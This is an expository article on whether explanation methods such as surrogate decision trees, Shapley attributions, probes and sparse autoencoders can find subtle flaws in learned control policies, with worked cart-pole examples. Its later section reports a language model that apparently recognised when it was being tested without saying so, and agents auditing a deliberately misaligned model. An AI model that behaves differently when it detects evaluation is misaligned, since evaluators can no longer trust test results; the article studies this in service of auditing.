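# Whether explanation methods can find subtle flaws in large learned policies

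## Learned policies, explanation methods and what counts as finding a flaw

A policy is a function that maps what a system observes to what it does. Engineers used to write policies by hand, but many are now produced by machine learning, from trial and error or from recorded examples. A learned policy is a long list of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. Explanation methods are techniques for working out what its output depends on, and one use for them is finding flaws. A flaw is a property of the policy that makes it act wrongly in some situations, even if those situations have not yet occurred. Explanation methods have found real flaws in small policies, but it is much less clear that they can find flaws in very large policies, or flaws that rarely affect what a policy does.

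The standard small example is cart-pole, in which a controller (a policy that steers a physical or simulated process) pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* lists the controller's four inputs: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fitted a 15-node decision tree to a high-scoring controller and could see from the tree that the push depended on the cart's position, which has no bearing on how a pole falls. By contrast, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current robot model with about 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which turns several camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction into a short run of movements. The older *OpenVLA* (2024), with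 7 billion parameters, takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 colour values, so a small tree that branches on single pixel values would explain very little.

Finding a flaw also requires knowing what a policy should depend on, and an explanation can at best show what it does depend on. In the version of cart-pole that *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines, the cart must also stay on the screen, so a successful tree branches on cart position first to bring the cart back when it strays. The same dependence is a flaw in the version without that requirement.

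### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy chooses an action, the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines the goal as maximizing the expected return, the total reward over time. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ below 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step for three steps gives a return of 2.71.

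Imitation learning uses recorded demonstrations instead of a reward. The algorithm raises the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's actions, usually by maximising the average logarithm of that probability. If a person moved a robot arm left, raising the policy's probability for that move from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the logarithm from −0.69 to −0.11. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 such demonstrations. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes how language-model agents first learn to imitate text, and developers then apply reinforcement learning, treating the writing of an answer as a series of decisions.

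Neither objective contains anything about the reason an action is right.

### Why a high score can coexist with a flaw

Suppose a controller pushes a cart with force w₁ × position + w₂ × velocity, and position and velocity are equal in every training situation. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) then all produce the same push, so the training data give no reason to prefer one. But at position 2 and velocity −1, the three controllers push with 2, −1 and 0.5, so the second pushes in the opposite direction from the other two. *CIVIL* (2025) derives the general result for linear policies that infinitely many weightings fit the demonstrations when correlation makes some inputs redundant.

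Testing on held-out data does not help, because those data contain the same misleading correlation as the training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a driving policy that can see a dashboard light that comes on with the brakes. The policy can learn to brake when the light is on and do well on recordings it has never seen. It can then drive badly, because the light now follows its own braking instead of an expert's.

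*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) formally states the condition for a shortcut. Let u stand for the factors that should determine the action and v for everything else in the scene. A shortcut can arise when u and v are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v). Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) created such a dependence in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained robot models in simulation to place a block left or right on instruction, with a brown background in every "left" demonstration and a white one in every "right" demonstration. Two large models, π0 and π0.5, succeeded in 94% and 97% of trials with the familiar pairings. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, both fell to 0%.

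Game-playing agents show the same pattern. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that a small proportion of counterexamples can matter and that a training set can easily lack them.

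A policy can score well because the score is wrong. Jagtap (2026), in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, warns that if a numerical error in a flow simulator yields an apparent gain in reward, training will produce a policy that exploits the error. Such a policy scores highly in the simulator but fails in a wind tunnel.

### Four families of explanation method

Most of the examples use one toy controller. Its inputs are the pole's tilt and the cart's position, each scaled from 0 to 1. It outputs the larger of the two and pushes right when that output exceeds 0.5. It should use only tilt, so its use of position is the flaw.

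Attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. When the inputs are the pixels of an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Suppose the tilt is 1.0 and the position is 0.8, so that the output is 1.0. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly, which gives 1 for tilt and 0 for position. Perturbation replaces an input, here with zero, and records how much the output drops. The drop is 0.2 for tilt, because position then sets the output at 0.8, and 0 for position. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Tilt adds 1.0 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.6, while position adds 0.8 or nothing, an average of 0.4. Only the Shapley value therefore shows that the controller uses position, although all three calculations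 are correct. Calculating it exactly also requires the output for every subset of inputs, which means 4 subsets here and 16 for cart-pole. An image has too many subsets for this to be practical, so tools such as SHAP approximate the value.

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model, such as a decision tree, fitted to imitate the complex one. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Suppose that in nine of ten recorded states, tilt and position lie on the same side of 0.5, and in the tenth the tilt is low and the position high. A tree with the single rule "push right if tilt exceeds 0.5" agrees with the controller in the first nine. Its fidelity is 90%, but it misses the flaw, which appears in the tenth state. The advantage of a surrogate is that it describes the whole policy, while an attribution describes one choice. Saulières calls the first kind of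 explanation global and the second local.

Counterfactual examples instead show the smallest change to the input that would change the action. The toy controller pushes right at a tilt of 0.2 and a position of 0.8. Lowering the position to 0.5 while keeping the tilt the same stops the push, which exposes the flaw, provided somebody thought to check this state. *STACHE* (2025) proposes a method of this kind and argues that attributions give scores where a person would want a concrete alternative situation. With camera images, the altered picture must also be kept plausible, since the smallest change in pixel values may not correspond to anything that could happen in a room.

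All of these except the gradient are black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. White-box methods also read or change the model's internals. The kind that has grown most around large models is used to interpret activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes on the way to an output. A linear probe is a weighted sum trained on labelled examples to read one chosen fact from an activation. With weights (−1, 1), the activation (1.2, 1.6) gives 0.4, and a positive result might mean "the cart is on the right". However, an activation can contain a fact that the model doesn't use. After Gerigk and colleagues retrained their robot models to follow the instruction, probes could still read the task from the visual features.

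A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features. It chooses them from a set with more directions than the activation has numbers. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the summed strengths of the active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written as 1.2 of the first plus 1.6 of the second, with strengths summing to 2.8, or as 2 of the third. Both are exact, but the penalty favours the single feature because 2 is less than 2.8. A person or a program must then work out what that feature stands for.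 Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the hoped-for result with an invented code of six numbers, (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5), whose active features mean "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". The feature for "gripper near the bowl" is off, so the gripper is about to close too early.

An explanation from any family of methods is faithful if it correctly identifies what the output depends on, and researchers test this by intervening. Cheng and colleagues describe the common test, in which researchers remove the inputs an explanation ranks highest and measure how far performance falls. For an internal feature, the equivalent test is to force the feature on and see whether the behaviour changes in the way its name implies.

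### What makes a flaw subtle

A subtle flaw is one that ordinary test scores do not show, which can happen in three distinct ways.

Tests can easily miss a rare flaw. If a flaw appears in a fraction p of episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task), the chance of missing it in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Gerigk and colleagues ran each configuration 20 times in their trials on a physical robot, which is a normal number for such work. Twenty trials would have an 82% chance of missing a flaw that appears once in 100 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears once in 10,000 episodes, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes.

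A flaw may also appear constantly but have little effect each time, and a small surrogate model can miss it. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, extracted surrogate trees from ten models that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale. Gender appeared in seven of the trees. Switching the gender label moved the average prediction by 0.31 to 0.70 points in those seven models, and by 0.11 to 0.32 points in the three whose trees left gender out.

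A flaw that depends on context can be large and reliable under narrow conditions but vanish in the average. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues also examined a model of diabetes risk. Across all patients, a record of abdominal pain was very weakly correlated with higher risk (0.008). Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it was correlated with lower risk (−0.098), as were several other unrelated complaints. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor. None of the complaints ranked among the model's 40 most influential features overall, so global importance scores would not have revealed the effect.

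Severity needs its own axis because it does not follow from the other three. Suppose one flaw makes a policy drop a cup in every tenth episode, and each drop does damage worth 1. The average damage is 0.1 per episode. A second flaw that does damage worth 100,000 in every ten-thousandth episode averages 10 per episode, a hundred times as much, yet a typical test would never trigger it. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach states far more harmful than an incompetent agent can.

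### Detecting a failure, confirming a flaw, discovering one

Claims that a method "finds problems" in a policy cover three different achievements. One is run-time failure detection, which means raising an alarm that the current episode is going wrong, without necessarily identifying anything wrong with the policy. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for robot models by probing their activations, and that also predicts the kind of failure. This is useful to an operator who can stop the arm, but the kind of failure describes the episode and may not show where the flaw that produced it lies.

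*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a case in which telling failures from successes was not enough to locate the flaw. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, each motion mostly occurred with one background colour. A method that trained classifiers to separate failed from successful states appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause of failure, but the actual cause was the white background.

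Explanations can also confirm a flaw that someone already suspects. In the cart-pole study, Bastani and colleagues asked participants whether the tree met a stated requirement, that the push should not depend on the cart's position. The suspicion came from physics, and the explanation resolved it. The diabetes case is closer to discovery, because no one had proposed in advance that nail fungus would lower a patient's predicted risk. The odd branch appeared in the tree first, and the physician explained it afterwards.

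Full flaw discovery means finding and correctly describing a flaw, ideally before it causes harm. It is the hardest of the three and the one that matters most for large policies, which have too many possible flaws to check one by one. Xing and colleagues showed that robot models take shortcuts but did not identify which shortcuts the models trained on large mixed datasets rely on, and they called for interpretability methods that could.

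### Measuring detection

Run-time alarms have well-established measures. The detection rate is the share of failing episodes that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful episodes that do. Suppose three failing episodes receive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three successful ones receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If scores above 0.5 trigger the alarm, the detection rate is two in three and the false alarm rate is one in three. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm without lowering the detection rate. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three failures, but the false alarm remains.

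AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, 8 of the 9 possible pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.89. Detectors with similar AUROCs can still differ in ways that matter in use. On π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.991 for their named features and 0.988 for the raw activations, yet the named features produced half as many false alarms. AUROC also doesn't account for how common failures are. If one episode in a thousand fails, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, about 98 of every 100 alarms will be false.

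For flaw discovery, the unit of counting is the policy rather than the episode. The detection rate is the share of flawed policies whose flaw the auditor (the person or AI agent who examines a policy for flaws) describes correctly. The false alarm rate is the share of sound policies in which the auditor reports a flaw. Measuring these rates requires a collection of policies for which someone already knows whether each has a flaw and what it is. Researchers can build one by deliberately training flaws into policies (planted flaws) or by collecting policies with unintended flaws that someone has since understood (natural flaws).

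## How explanations exposed flaws in small controllers

Explanations have exposed flaws in individual small controllers, but these cases don't show how often they would find flaws across a collection of policies. The cart-pole study is the most instructive case because Bastani and colleagues describe the method completely and the policy is small enough to check.

### Extracting a tree from the cart-pole policy

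Bastani and colleagues started from a policy that amounts to a lookup table. They divided each of the four inputs into seven bins, which gives 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations. They used random samples to estimate where each push leads and what reward follows. They then computed the best push for each combination by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states it leads to. This policy earned a reward of 200, the maximum.

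Their extraction algorithm is a black-box method, and it works as follows:

1. Fit a probability distribution to 100 recorded states. The distribution is a mixture of bell curves, each of which treats the four inputs as independent.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf and always gives the policy's most common action.
3. For each leaf, draw 200 new states from the part of the distribution that reaches that leaf, and ask the policy for its action in each.
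4. Use the answers to find the input and threshold that best separate left pushes from right pushes.
5. Split the leaf where this improves the tree most, and repeat from step 3 until the tree reaches its size limit or no split helps.

The algorithm measures improvement by the drop in Gini impurity, which says how mixed the policy's actions are within a region. For a region C, the impurity is

H(C) = P(C) × (1 − Σₐ P(a | C)²),

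where P(C) is the chance that a state falls in the region and P(a | C) is the share of states there in which the policy takes action a. Splitting the region at threshold t of input xᵢ gains

G(i, t) = H(C) − H(C and xᵢ ≤ t) − H(C and xᵢ > t).

Suppose the policy pushes right in half of all states, which gives an impurity of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. A split on pole angle might give two equal halves in which the policy pushes right 90% and 10% of the time. Each half contributes 0.5 × (1 − 0.81 − 0.01) = 0.09 to the impurity after the split, so the gain is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. If a split on cart position gives 60% and 40%, each half contributes 0.24 and the gain is only 0.02. The algorithm would split on angle first, and would split on cart position later only if the size limit allowed it.

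Step 3 is the main difference from CART, the standard tree-fitting algorithm, which uses only the recorded states. A 15-node tree has eight leaves, so 100 recorded states provide only about a dozen per leaf, which is very few for placing a threshold. In a companion workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues used each algorithm to fit a 31-node tree to a cart-pole policy. Their tree agreed with the policy in 86.8% of test states and CART's in 83.8%. But when the trees steered the cart, theirs earned a reward of 190 and CART's earned 35.6.

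Bastani and colleagues also prove that, with enough samples, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. Even that tree may be too small to match the policy. With limited samples, some branches also depend on which samples happen to be drawn. When they repeatedly extracted trees from their diabetes model, pairs of trees agreed on 52% of their nodes on average with 2,000 samples per estimate, and on 67% with 20,000. A surprising branch therefore needs checking against the policy before anyone calls it a flaw.

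### Two broken symmetries

The physics of cart-pole implies that moving the whole scene sideways should not change a sound policy's push, and that mirroring the scene should reverse it. The 15-node tree violated both requirements, and so did a decision set (a short list of if-then rules) that the researchers fitted to the same policy with a different algorithm.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether people could read the explanations by asking 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning whether each one satisfied the rules. A majority answered every question correctly. The researchers then compared the answers implied by the explanations with the policy's behaviour, and all of them matched, which is evidence that the asymmetries were in the policy and not just in the surrogates.

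The authors offer a likely cause for each asymmetry. The simulation always started the cart from a similar position, so position and velocity were highly correlated and the policy could use either one. The pole also usually fell to the left first, so the policy concentrated on catching it there, which requires moving the cart left. They inferred from the explanations that the policy might generalise poorly if the cart started elsewhere or the pole first fell the other way. They report no trial that changed the starting conditions and measured the reward, so the study shows that the policy depended on cart position but not how much this could reduce the reward.

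The size of the tree mattered too. In the companion paper, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with only seven nodes, which earned a reward of 152.3. It pushes right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. This rule treats left and right differently. By watching an animation, they traced the asymmetry to the training data, in which the cart first moves left and leaves the states where it moves right relatively unexplored. The rule does not use cart position, so if the underlying policy had the same dependence on position, the smaller tree would not show it.

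### A readable tree as the policy

A surrogate always leaves some doubt about whether it matches the original. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) removed this doubt in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* by training a decision tree as the policy itself. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts parameters by following slopes, but a yes-or-no split has no useful slope. Their method, SYMPOL, therefore chooses actions with the hard split and calculates updates with the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. After pruning, its trees had about 50 nodes on average.

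In DistShift, a small grid world, an agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The goal and the lava were in the same places in every training episode. SYMPOL solved the task consistently, but when the researchers read its tree, they found that the agent had not learned to seek the goal. It avoided lava and kept an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. This was enough to reach the goal because the goal was always in the top right corner.

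Marton and colleagues then ran the kind of test missing from the cart-pole study. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new policy solved the randomised grids. Its tree now included branches for recognising the goal and walking into it.

This is good evidence that the explanation was right, but weaker evidence that explanations are needed to find such flaws. DistShift exists to test for this kind of failure, so the researchers knew roughly what to look for. The neural-network policies also got stuck, which anyone could have seen by moving the goal. The tree showed why the policy would fail before any test. Readable policies also scored worse on some other tasks, which limits readability as a general strategy. On a simulated moon landing, a neural network scored 241 and SYMPOL scored −57.

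Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) came closer to real discovery in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They built agents that base their decisions on human-readable concepts, namely the objects in a game and the relations between them. Using these agents, they identified and corrected a previously unknown misalignment in the video game Pong.

### Readable policies can still hide flaws

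*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) improved on the earlier tree extraction with an algorithm called VIPER. One of the extracted trees earned a perfect score on a toy version of Pong, in which the state is five numbers and a paddle must stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree could never lose. Because the ball and the tree both follow rules that are linear within each region of the state space, a solver can search all starting states at once for one from which the ball fails to return to the upper half of the screen within 40 steps. The solver found a starting state from which the paddle misses the ball. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

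VIPER's trees can have hundreds of nodes, so it is unsurprising that a solver found what a reader might miss. But a flaw can also escape notice in a single line of algebra. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, fitted short formulas to a neural network that swings a pendulum upright. One formula sets the torque to

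−[(1.30ω + 4.18 sin θ) cos θ + 0.36 sin θ] / 0.52,

where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. It averaged a return of −207 per 200-step episode, compared with −149 for the network, where 0 is the best possible. The researchers then searched for the worst starting states. For a formula of this length, in the same simulator that they had used for training, they found a 1,000-step run with a return of −9,869.6.

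That number is 1,000 times −π², the penalty for hanging motionless straight down. Both sin θ and ω are zero in that position, so every term of the formula is zero and the controller applies no torque. A reader can find this flaw from the formula alone, but only by thinking to substitute that state.

In the same search, the neural network's worst run scored −426.4. Cyranka and colleagues generally found more persistent bad behaviour in the simplified controllers than in the network. An auditor who reads a surrogate can therefore also report a flaw that the original policy doesn't have.

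### Breaking a correlation on purpose

An auditor can also change the policy's inputs and observe how its behavior changes, instead of fitting a readable copy. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) presents such a method for detecting causal confusion, in which a policy relies on an input that merely correlates with the one that matters.

The method first selects critical states, to which the policy assigns a higher value than to any state it could reach in one step. These usually come just before a reward. In each critical state, the method changes one input, and keeps the change only if the policy encountered the resulting state at most once in its recorded experience. It also trains comparison policies that cannot use certain inputs. If the original policy does much worse from the altered state than one of the comparison policies, the method reports causal confusion. The comparison is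 needed because some changes make the task impossible for every policy.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on planted flaws. In one task, a taxi collects a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid and drives to a destination. The researchers added an input describing the passenger, which correlated with the destination, and scrambled the destination input during training so that the policy had to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states and flagged confusion in four of them, one for each possible drop-off point. It correctly flagged nothing at the pick-up points, where the destination is irrelevant. In the other task, the policy had learned to follow the car in front and ignore the traffic light. The method flagged confusion in one of two critical states, when the light was red but the car ahead drove on. After the researchers retrained both policies to use the right inputs in those situations,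 the method flagged no confusion in either policy.

The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Five inputs have 32 possible subsets, and the researchers trained comparison policies for only four. The traffic task's six inputs have 64, and they used three. In both tasks, one of the chosen subsets left out the misleading input, so the correct answer was among a few options the researchers had selected in advance. They describe the work as exploratory, and they inspected the reported states by hand.

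### An attribution that looked wrong

The remaining case uses attributions on an industrial problem. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to run a tool factory's air compressors. On a representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. One version has seven inputs: the air pressure, three demand forecasts and the current levels of three compressors.

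The researchers calculated approximate Shapley values for this version after only five training iterations. The first compressor's level ranked as the most influential input, ahead of pressure and forecast demand. That is implausible, because pressure shows directly whether supply is keeping up with demand. In the fully trained policy, pressure was the most influential input.

An implausible attribution accompanied a bad policy in this case. However, Bezold and colleagues chose this checkpoint because they already knew the policy was barely trained, and its poor performance would have revealed that anyway. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well.

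Their results for the trained policy show why the method is hard to use for discovering flaws. The Shapley values again ranked the first compressor's level above the nearest demand forecast, while gradients ranked the forecast higher. The authors judged this policy physically plausible. In a related version, the fixed-speed compressor tended to have negative Shapley values when it was switched off, which they call counterintuitive and leave for further study. Either result could be a subtle flaw or a harmless interaction between inputs, and the attributions are not enough to tell which.

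### What the successes depended on

These controllers all had few inputs, and each input had a meaning. Cart-pole has four, toy Pong five and the compressor policy seven. A 15-node tree has seven splits, enough to test every cart-pole input. The diabetes model has 384 inputs, and the 31-node tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from it has 15 splits, so it can test at most 4% of the inputs. For an image given to OpenVLA, a tree of that size could test only 0.01% of the colour values.

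Researchers have often avoided this problem by giving the policy better inputs. Bastani and colleagues applied VIPER to Atari Pong using a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels. For Atari agents that do see pixels, researchers have turned to saliency maps. Marton (2026) acknowledges in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text. ReCCoVER has a similar difficulty because each additional input doubles the number of subsets, so twenty inputs have more than a million subsets.

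The researchers also had a standard for judging the cart-pole explanation, because the system's symmetries are exact and hold in every state. One branch on cart position is therefore enough to raise a well-founded suspicion. The diabetes model had no such standard, so the researchers needed a physician to make sense of the odd branch. The physician explained it by a recent visit to a doctor, and the patient data supported this: among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit had a higher diabetes risk than those with one. For a household robot, the standard would change with every instruction. For example, the position of a book matters for fetching a cup only if the book is in the way.

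The flaw must also affect many states. The agent in DistShift followed the wall throughout its route, so the flaw made up nearly all of its policy. Averaging hides a flaw that is confined to a small region. Suppose one input changes a policy's output by 0.5, but only in 0.5% of states, so its average effect is 0.0025. Another input that changes the output by 0.05 in every state has an average effect 20 times as large, and would rank far higher by global importance score.

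This is why the misleading diagnoses in the diabetes model were missing from its 40 most influential inputs. The tree did reveal the effect, because a tree can split off a subgroup and then describe what happens inside it. But the subgroup was probably not small, since 30% of the patients had the main high-cholesterol diagnosis. In the student-grade models, Bastani and colleagues used trees to find the students whose predictions depended most on gender, and those subgroups contained 18% to 39% of the students. These results show that trees can find context-dependent flaws when the context is common, but not whether they can do so when it is rare.

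Finally, the surrogate has to fit the policy closely where the flaw is. If a policy acts wrongly in 0.5% of states, a surrogate with 99% fidelity could omit the flaw completely. The 31-node cart-pole tree had a fidelity of 86.8%, so it disagreed with the policy in 13.2% of test states, about 26 times the share that such a flaw would affect.

The extraction algorithm would also be unlikely to pick out such a flaw. If the policy pushes left everywhere except in the flawed 0.5% of states, the total impurity is 1 − 0.995² − 0.005² ≈ 0.01, so isolating the flaw can't reduce impurity by more than that. A region with 10% of states and an even mixture of actions contributes 0.05, so a tree with few splits will usually split there instead. The algorithm may not even encounter the flaw, because 200 states drawn from the whole distribution would include only one flawed state on average, with a 37% chance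 of including none. Sampling within leaves helps only if earlier splits happen to have narrowed the search to the right region.

People may still take high fidelity as a reason for trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) point out in *How do I fool you?* that a high-fidelity explanation may not accurately reflect the model's biases. In a study with domain experts, they showed that misleading explanations can be used to manipulate users' trust in a model.

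Fidelity also counts all states equally, although a mistake loses far more reward in some states than in others. In the VIPER paper, Bastani and colleagues construct a task of T steps in which one surrogate disagrees with the original policy on a share of steps that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, yet receives no reward. Another surrogate disagrees on a share that does not shrink, yet receives almost the maximum reward. VIPER therefore gives more weight to states in which the worst action would lose a lot of reward. This helps to produce a surrogate that performs well, but the weights come from the original policy's estimates of future reward. If the policy never learned that a rare state is dangerous, that state will not get extra weight.

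Small disagreements can also accumulate, because each action a controller takes affects what it observes next. A surrogate with 99% fidelity disagrees with the policy twice on average in a 200-step episode, and after the first disagreement it may be in a state that the policy would never have reached. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) address this in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* by fitting a surrogate to both the controller's individual outputs and the path that the system follows. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a small wheeled robot that avoids obstacles.

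## Four views on whether the success carries over

Researchers disagree about whether explanation methods can do for a large policy what Bastani and colleagues' decision tree did for cart-pole. Some expect newer methods to scale. Sceptics think explanations of large models are too unreliable, especially for finding flaws that nobody suspects. Pragmatists want to measure what explanations add to ordinary testing, and advocates of readable policies would avoid training opaque ones. These positions overlap, and Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has made one of the sceptics' best arguments and is also a leading pragmatist. Most of the recent debate concerns language models, and it is unclear how much applies to policies that control robots or play games.

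### The case that the methods scale

Testing shows what a policy does in the situations tested. The policy's parameters also determine what it would do in every other situation, so someone who could interpret them might find a flaw before it caused a failure. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out.

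This only helps if the model's internals contain useful information that its behaviour has not yet shown. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the most direct evidence that they do. The method uses two copies of the language model under study. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the reconstruction is (1.0, 1.5), the squared error is 0.05. Training adjusts both copies to reduce this error, which favours descriptions that carry a lot of information about the activation.

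The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this finding. This matters to auditors because a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* also describes a flaw that arose naturally. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. The researchers already knew about the symptom, so the method helped them diagnose the flaw, not discover it.

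Supporters also argue that large models contain parts that people can isolate and name. If so, an auditor could check whether a robot's policy depends on the concept "white background" instead of examining 150,528 colour values. Goodfire, a startup that builds interpretability tools, makes a particularly strong version of this claim about neurons, the individual units inside a network. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. It also found that most neurons had a single identifiable role and that automatically written explanations predicted when they would be active. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites interpretable circuits, groups of features that together carry out a calculation,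 in both language and image models.

However, the 2.9% figure is an average, so it could hide neurons that matter only on rare prompts. The title of the post by testingthewaters suggests that how readable a model appears depends on the prompts researchers use to study it. A neuron with one clear role on ordinary text might have another role on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

Even if every part of a model is readable, reading all of it would take a person a long time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has 458,752 neurons in its main processing layers. At five minutes each, a person would need about 38,000 hours, or 19 working years, to describe them. AI systems can do this work much faster and can also follow up on what they find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with access to the written descriptions outperformed the baselines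 on a benchmark that required them to investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. The agents could succeed even without seeing the data used to train the flaw into the model. This is closer to flaw discovery than the language-switching case, although the flaw was planted.

These results come largely from companies with a stake in the answer. Goodfire's business is interpretability, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership. But the research programme has wider support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the evaluation group Apollo Research and several universities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work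 out the calculations inside a network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a finished program.

### The case that explanations persuade without being faithful

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere, and users generally don't know where. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a user who cannot identify the other 10% has little reason to trust it in any particular case.

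A surrogate can give the same outputs as a model for different reasons, so close agreement doesn't solve this. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be rearrested. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a model that uses only those two. ProPublica's result therefore did not establish whether COMPAS used race.

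Saliency maps have a different weakness. They can show which parts of an input a network relies on, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the first might think that the network had identified the dog for sensible reasons. Atrey and colleagues raised a related concern about game-playing agents by checking whether interventions on the game supported the explanations people drew from saliency maps.

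Newer methods have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on versions of the same models with random parameters. In many settings, the usual quality scores were similar for both. A model with random parameters has learned nothing from text, so a high score doesn't prove that a feature's description captures something the model learned. The written descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce may have a similar problem. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, so the two copies could in principle learn to use wording that helps with reconstruction but misleads a human reader. This is why the researchers' checks with other methods matter.

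Rudin's general argument shows less than it may seem to, because an auditor only needs an explanation to be right about the flaw, not about everything. The cart-pole tree exposed a real dependence even though it was an imperfect copy of its policy. An auditor can often check whether an explanation is right about a flaw by intervening.

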